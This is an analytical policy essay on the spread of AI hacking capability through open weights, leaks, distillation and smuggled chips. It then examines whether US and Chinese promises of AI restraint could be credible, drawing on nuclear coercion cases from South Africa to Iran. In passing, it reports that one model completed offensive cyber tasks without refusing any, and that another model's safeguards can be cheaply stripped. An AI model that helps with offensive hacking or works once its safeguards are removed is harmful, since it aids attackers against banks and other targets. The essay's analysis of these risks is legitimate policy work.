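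GLM-5.3 is weaker at longer attacks. Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a slightly different assessment. But GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

Earlier claims that Chinese models had caught up were less well founded. In June, soon after the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, security researchers said that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding security flaws (NDTV, *China's New AI Cybersecurity Tool On Par With Anthropic's Mythos*). In CAISI and AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 did no better than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older and weaker than Mythos. Even so, the June order could not restrict access to a model that a Chinese company had published.

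Attackers don't always need the best model. An investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China cites reports that someone used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the early autumn. If the reports are correct, defenders can't assume they are safe merely because open models are behind the frontier.

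A capability can also spread if someone steals or leaks a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. About a week later someone with access leaked them online for anyone to download, which made the restriction useless. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, so criminals would gain nothing.

Capabilities can also spread through distillation. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* describes a congressional letter accusing Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts for millions of interactions with American models. The method has limits. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a CAISI test of writing exploits, more than GLM-5.2 but far below the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may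 explain the gap. This may be because copying teaches a model only what the original shows its users, and American companies restrict what their models show about hacking.

Independent development is slower but much harder to prevent. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods, which gives a rough idea of how long independent development would take them. A small group without their money and staff would have to wait for training costs to fall, which could take years.

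Smuggled chips make independent development easier. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

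That range matters because training time depends on the number of chips. As a rough calculation, if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 140,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. With 6,000 chips, which would cost about $160 million, the same run would take more than a year. In practice, few buyers could assemble the larger cluster, because smuggled chips are divided among many of them.

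### What American chip controls have achieved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2026 it relaxed them for some chips, including the H200, by agreeing to consider licence applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. By late November it had tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. The policy in late 2026 is a mixture of licences and bans and could easily change again.

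The controls seem to have limited China's computing capacity more than the quality of its models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. The data-centre comparison covers just two sites, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so it doesn't measure the gap in total computing capacity between the countries.

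Chip scarcity has also encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently. Many design models that activate only the part relevant to each query, and Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes their focus on efficiency partly to the American restrictions. Because these developers publish their weights, people everywhere, including criminals, benefit from the savings. This is a drawback of the restrictions, though developers short of money would have had reason to economise anyway.

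Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so a short lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. China also gained from distillation, state support and its own engineers' skill. A benchmark lag doesn't measure how many copies of a model a state can run. A state with a fourteenth of the compute can run only about a fourteenth as many copies of the same model, which would matter a great deal in a large cyber campaign or an automated research programme.

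### American companies that use Chinese models

The House investigation, which the committees' Republican chairs published on 20 November 2026, shows how far open models have spread among ordinary businesses. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and thought replacing one of them could take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how many firms use such models.

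Congressional committee chairs Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar compare the spread of Chinese AI models to that of Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the two want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want American developers to offer competitive open models.

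The evidence that companies depend on these models is fairly strong, because it comes from the companies themselves. The chairs also argue that we can no longer safely assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. CAISI's estimate of about four months supports this claim, while Barry's estimate of six to seven does not. The chairs' report also says that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

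A ban on using Chinese models in federal systems could reduce American dependence on them, but criminals could still download the models. An American alternative would spread the same capabilities if it were equally good at hacking, so it would need testing before release.

### The delay each restriction can buy

The table gives rough judgements based on the evidence above. Each delay starts when a frontier model first has the capability, unless otherwise noted.

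| Restriction | Whom it delays | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|
| One developer withholds its weights | Anyone who relies on open models | About 2 to 8 months |
| Every capable developer withholds its weights and prevents theft | Terrorists, criminals and small companies | About 3 to 6 years in the $100 million example |
| American developers prevent theft but not distillation | Chinese developers | About 6 or 7 months |
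| They also stop rivals from learning their methods | Chinese developers | About 7 months more |
| The United States limits chip exports | Mainly rival states | Unknown in months, but probably a large reduction in the number of copies they can run |

The second row is the most uncertain because it extends old or indirect cost trends for several years. It also assumes that attackers can't misuse a model through a company's own service, and it leaves out the laboratory work that a biological attack would require.

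A single American company can give defenders a few extra months by withholding a model, and a chip ban can shrink a rival state's programme. But keeping a capability from terrorists for years would require Chinese developers to withhold the weights of their best models too, and Z.ai has shown only that it will wait two weeks.

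## Can a state trust a promise that its restraint will not be exploited?

Chinese developers are unlikely to withhold their best models for years unless their government believes the United States won't use the time to pull further ahead. American officials would have the same worry about China. The best evidence on when governments believe promises not to exploit their restraint comes from nuclear diplomacy, where such promises usually came with a threat.

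Strong states are often bad at getting their way by threatening others. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how scholars count. Pauly argues that threatened governments often believe the threat but doubt the coercive assurance, the promise that they will be safe if they comply, which Schelling thought every threat needs. The usual explanation is that they think the threat is a bluff or that they can bear the pain. American officials seem to give coercive assurances little attention. In the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, Pauly counted, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances.

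### The assurance dilemma

Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that the steps a state takes to make a threat more credible can make its promise not to punish a rival that complies less credible. A state that moves bombers within range of a rival shows that it can attack, but also that it could still attack after the rival had disarmed. Recruiting allies makes a state's sanctions hurt more, but each ally may have its own reasons for keeping the sanctions in place.

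A threatened government can have several reasons to expect punishment whatever it does. The talks may be a cover for war, as when Japan kept negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding to fight. The same sanctions may serve several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. The negotiator may not control the punishment. In 2017, the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift some sanctions on Russia. A concession may also reveal something new, as when a government admits to one secret laboratory and gives its enemies reason to suspect others.

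Pauly suggests a remedy for each of the last three problems. The state making the threat can attach a separate punishment to each demand, keep potential spoilers out of the bargaining, and tell the other government what it already knows, so that a confession reveals nothing new.

### When compliance pays

A simple condition shows how threats and promises work together. A state complies if

(chance of punishment if it defies − chance if it complies) × harm > value of what it gives up

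Suppose the threatened punishment would do 100 units of harm and the state values its weapons programme at 40. If the chance of punishment is 90 per cent when the state keeps the programme and 10 per cent when it gives it up, complying reduces its expected harm by 80. That is more than 40, so it complies. Now suppose its rival's threat becomes more credible but its promise not to punish compliance becomes less so, and the chances change to 95 and 60 per cent. Complying now reduces expected harm by only 35, so the state keeps its programme despite the more credible threat.

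A harsher punishment can make up for a weak promise. If the harm rises to 120, the same 35-point drop in the chance of punishment lowers the expected harm by 42, and the state gives in. But if the chance of punishment is the same whether or not the state gives in, no threatened harm, however large, will persuade it.

### An experiment with a hypothetical Chinese threat

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested whether power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises less so. In March 2018 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans online. Each respondent played a policy adviser in a scenario set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China says it wants peaceful relations but threatens to put pressure on American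 forces in the East China Sea if the United States refuses.

The researchers randomly varied whether respondents read that China or the United States had military superiority in the region. They also randomly varied whether respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam or had since pressed Vietnam for more. The table shows the average effect of each change, before adjusting for characteristics such as age and party. Respondents rated the threat and the promise on five-point scales and their willingness to resist on a four-point scale.

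| Change in the scenario | Belief that China would carry out its threat | Belief that China would hold back if the US complied | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is stronger in the region | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its earlier agreement | No clear effect | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Greater strength made the promise less credible, as the dilemma predicts, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so people became more willing to give in. A record of restraint made people about 13 per cent less willing to resist, and it did not weaken the threat. Cebul and colleagues think the balance could be different for a country whose threats are already highly credible, because more power would add little to the threat and could still damage the promise. The experiment did not test that case, because the typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out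 its threat.

The effects are real but modest. China's record explained about 2 per cent of the variation in how far people trusted its promise, and its strength explained less than 1 per cent. The respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, although results were similar among those who most resembled policymakers. Above all, the dispute was over small islands that another country administers. A government might be much less trusting if it had to give up something it considered essential to its survival.

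### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

Real nuclear disputes have much higher stakes. Pauly counts 21 attempts to use threats of sanctions or force against a nuclear programme, of which 15 (71 per cent) won some concession. This measure of success is generous because it counts temporary concessions and cases where the state kept much of its expertise. He then uses archives and interviews to study four countries in detail.

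South Africa had little reason to think that a nuclear concession would bring relief, because other governments were also punishing it for apartheid. In the mid-1980s, the Reagan administration tried to separate the nuclear issue from apartheid, until Congress passed broad sanctions against apartheid. South Africa built a small arsenal and later dismantled it. Pauly argues that it did so mainly because white leaders were unwilling to leave the weapons to a government elected by the Black majority, so the dismantling is not good evidence that promises work.

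Iraq destroyed its nuclear programme after the 1991 Gulf War but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. Over the 1990s its leaders came to believe that nothing they did would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". If sanctions would continue either way, he had no reason to cooperate with inspectors. It is hard to assign blame in this case, because Iraq's own concealment gave other governments good reason to doubt it.

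Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Many people credited the invasion of Iraq that year, which made American threats very credible. Pauly found that the invasion and Saddam's capture also made Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, more afraid that he would be attacked even if he disarmed. American and British negotiators excluded people who might have derailed the talks, and showed the Libyans intelligence from the smuggling network that had supplied them. Qaddafi took the risk, but eight years later American and British air power helped rebels overthrow him.

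### Iran from 2003 to December 2026

Iran also scaled back its weapons work in 2003 because it feared an American attack, although nobody had offered it much assurance. Pauly explains this by arguing that a severe enough threat can make even a poor promise worth accepting. The compliance condition allows for this, but that makes his theory harder to refute, because whenever a state complies without much assurance, one can say that the threat must have been severe. He adds that Iran's concession was only partial and that its nuclear work became more secretive.

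The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is stronger evidence for the theory. Iran accepted limits and close inspection in return for relief from nuclear sanctions. The Obama administration kept these sanctions separate from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy, and limited Congress's ability to block relief. Pauly finds that Iran began serious talks after the threat of an Israeli attack had receded, which is hard to explain if fear alone brings concessions. Qaddafi's fall four years earlier did not stop Iran from making a deal.

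President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, arguing that more pressure would produce a better agreement. Iran then expanded its programme and restricted inspections. Talks on a new agreement were under way when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, according to The National's *No plans for new US nuclear talks, says Iran's Foreign Minister* (2025). The United States joined the attack and bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Afterwards, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites.

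On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar's take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), Pauly warned that Khamenei's successors might conclude that Iran should have built a bomb sooner. A ceasefire followed on 8 April. WSOC-TV's *US and Iran end ceasefire talks and Vance heads home* reported that talks in Islamabad produced neither the guaranteed end to the war that Iran wanted nor the commitment not to seek a nuclear weapon that the United States wanted from Iran.

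The US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June promising that their countries would not attack each other. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that the Israeli prime minister said the memorandum did not bind Israel. Trump threatened to resume attacks if talks failed. Within about two weeks the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back.

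Later negotiations stalled over Iran's enriched uranium. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asked what use an agreement would be if war resumed two months later. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and stop enriching, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. In early December Trump said he was not seeking an agreement, according to 24 Chasa's *Тръмп*, a Bulgarian account of a Reuters story. On 5 December Araghchi hinted that Iran might change its nuclear doctrine, according to Ghanem's *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (2026).

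These events fit Pauly's theory well. Iran has faced credible threats from two countries with different demands, one of which attacked during negotiations. *The Ambiguity Spiral in Iran* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) notes that Trump also repeatedly changed his stated aims for the war. A government can't gain safety through concessions if it doesn't know which ones are required. But Iran might refuse American terms even if it trusted every promise, because it also wants to keep enriching uranium and to profit from the Strait of Hormuz.

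### "Stop the project or we will sabotage it"

Pauly's four cases all concern nuclear programmes, so applying them to AI requires some inference. Hendrycks and colleagues do offer something in return for compliance, because under MAIM a state that stops seeking AI dominance may keep its ordinary AI industry. They also intend the threat to apply to every state, so an American bid for dominance would invite Chinese sabotage.

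But the promise to leave ordinary AI projects alone may be unusually hard to believe. China and the United States also disagree about Taiwan, trade, chip smuggling and the copying of American models. If Beijing stopped one project, it might still expect sabotage over one of these other disputes. To prove it had stopped, it might have to reveal where its chips are and what they are running, which is much of what a saboteur needs to know.

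Covert sabotage is harder to recognise than an air strike. Iran knows when someone has bombed it, but a developer whose permitted training run fails may not know whether a bug or sabotage caused the failure. Mistrust could therefore grow even if the United States kept its promise not to sabotage such runs, and it would struggle to prove that it had.

Whether the stronger side also stops may matter even more than whether the weaker side trusts its promise, because it changes how much the weaker side loses by complying. Suppose the weaker side would lose 90 by stopping alone, because its rival would pull far ahead, but only 20 if both stopped. In the earlier example, complying with the well-assured threat reduced expected harm by 80, which is not enough to make a state stop alone. Complying with the badly assured threat reduced it by only 35, but that is enough if both stop. A government that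 wants its rival to halt a dangerous project would therefore do well to offer to halt its own.

Under MAIM, a state's assurance that its restraint will not be exploited depends partly on its ability to enforce the rule. If China could not reliably sabotage American projects, the rule would be mutual in name only, because China would be relying on American goodwill and the United States would be best placed to exploit the arrangement.

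### Chip controls that no concession would lift

American chip controls include no comparable promise. Licensing decisions depend on who is buying a chip and for what purpose, but the rules don't offer China unrestricted access to chips in return for limits on its frontier models. Amodei's main argument for the controls is about who builds the most powerful models, so China can't answer it by training its own more carefully. American companies would also keep building better models while the controls were in force.

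The controls stay whether or not China shows restraint, so restraint barely lowers its chance of being punished. Under the compliance condition, the controls therefore give China almost no reason for restraint, however much they hurt. They do give it a reason to build its own chip industry. This is an inference from the design of the controls, but it fits what Chinese leaders say. Xi Jinping told President Biden in November 2023 that suppressing China's technology was an attempt to hold back its development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published a month earlier, opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology.

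Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, has made a similar complaint about restrictions on open-source models. Such statements are weak evidence of what China would accept, because officials have an interest in complaining about controls that hurt their country. China's investment in domestic chips is better evidence that it does not expect good conduct to get the controls lifted. None of these statements is about sabotage, so we can only guess how Beijing would judge a promise not to sabotage its projects.

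Supporters of chip controls can reasonably reply that the controls slow China down whether or not China trusts the United States, because China can't train models on chips it doesn't have. But the controls give Washington bargaining power only if it is willing to lift some of them. It could say which controls would end in return for which verified limits, and leave the others out of the deal. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" is closer to such an offer, since it would give states that accept regulation a share of the benefits.

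### What could make a promise believable

A record of restraint has the best experimental support, but it takes years to build. Beijing sees an American record that includes leaving the Iran agreement, helping to overthrow Qaddafi and repeatedly changing the chip rules. Washington has worries about China's record too, including large-scale chip smuggling. Smaller agreements, such as the planned channel for AI incidents, would let each side see whether the other keeps its word. But keeping them would prove little about a larger promise, because even a state that planned to cheat later would find them easy to keep.

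Third parties can help arrange a deal but may not be able to guarantee it. In 2023 the United States released $6 billion of Iranian money to Qatar, which was to oversee how it was spent, in exchange for five prisoners. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel that October, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any of it. Outside powers can sometimes enforce a settlement that ends a civil war, but none is strong enough to enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

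Reciprocal steps reduce what each side can lose. A state that gives up something worth 40 all at once loses all 40 if the other side breaks its promise, but if it does so in four equal steps and waits for a response each time, it loses only 10 at the first betrayal. The steps must be small enough that neither side gains a decisive advantage from one of them. A concession is also safer if the side making it can take it back. The United States can't recall chips it has exported, but it can cut off access to chips in data centres abroad. Rented computing power would therefore be a safer first concession for the United States, although China would value it less because access could be withdrawn.

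A state's promise is more convincing when breaking it would hurt that state. Some scholars think public promises help because leaders lose political support when they break them, but Cebul and colleagues doubt that voters reliably punish leaders this way. A commitment that leaves both sides vulnerable is probably stronger. Aarne and Petrie's idea of chips that stop working unless the rival renews their licences would let each side respond at once if the other cheated. Pauly similarly expects promises between equals to be more believable than promises to weak states, because equals can punish each other for cheating. This is one reason to be more optimistic about promises between the United States and China than about promises to Iran or Libya.

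Inspection can show each side whether the other has stopped, which neither a good reputation nor a mediator can do. But it can't show what a state will do next year. Iraq stopped cooperating partly because inspections did not bring relief from sanctions. The attacks of June 2025 led Iran to shut inspectors out of the sites they most needed to see. A state that wants to rely on inspection therefore has to refrain from using force while the inspectors are working.

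### The argument that reassurance invites exploitation

Many officials would draw the opposite lesson and worry more about looking weak. In 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because he wanted to show what happens to those who take Americans hostage. On this view, a state that offers relief too easily teaches its rivals to create crises and wait for concessions.

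The Iranian memorandum of June 2026 met the same objection. Davenport reports that members of both American parties called it a win for Iran because it relaxed sanctions immediately in return for vague nuclear commitments. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* finds that most American policymakers since the Cold War have shared Schelling's belief in fighting for "a reputation for action". North Korea is the most worrying example for advocates of reassurance. It accepted limits in 1994, the arrangement collapsed in 2003, and it now has nuclear weapons.

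Coercive assurance is less vulnerable to this objection than general friendliness, because it keeps the threat in place against a state that defies the demand. In the survey experiment, a record of restraint did not make China's threat less credible. But China had kept its word in that scenario without making concessions to win cooperation, so the result doesn't settle whether generous concessions make a state look weak. The objection is strongest where a concession permanently helps a rival, as exported chips would, and weaker where a state promises only not to launch an attack it could still carry out later.

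### When the balance of power is moving

Even a sincere promise can fail if keeping it becomes less attractive over time, and a concession can cause this by letting the stronger side demand more. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938, it also lost its border fortifications, so Germany could demand more. In 1876 Hawaii signed a trade agreement that made its sugar growers dependent on American buyers. When the agreement came up for renewal, the United States used this dependence to get exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

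AI could move the balance much faster. Suppose a state values its most advanced project at 40, and punishment or exploitation would each do it 100 units of harm. If it refuses to stop the project, it faces a 90 per cent chance of punishment. If it stops, it sees only a 10 per cent chance that its rival will exploit this today. Stopping therefore reduces its expected harm by 80, so it should comply. But if the rival continues its own research and its lead grows, the chance of exploitation might reach 55 per cent within a few years. Stopping would then reduce expected harm by only 35, which is less than the project is worth, so a state that looks ahead would refuse from the start. This could happen even if the rival's leaders are sincere today, because they may not know what they, or their successors, will want when they have far more power.

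The stronger side has a similar fear. If the United States paused and China secretly continued, a lead of several months could disappear before American intelligence noticed. Each government might reject a bargain that would suit both today, because neither can predict who would be ahead when it had to be enforced.

Short, renewable agreements would reduce the problem, because neither side would have to trust a promise further ahead than it could predict the balance. Limits that stop the gap between the two countries from growing would help more. A rule that both halt at the same point, and that each may resume if the other does, relies less on goodwill than a promise by the leader to stay ahead and behave well.
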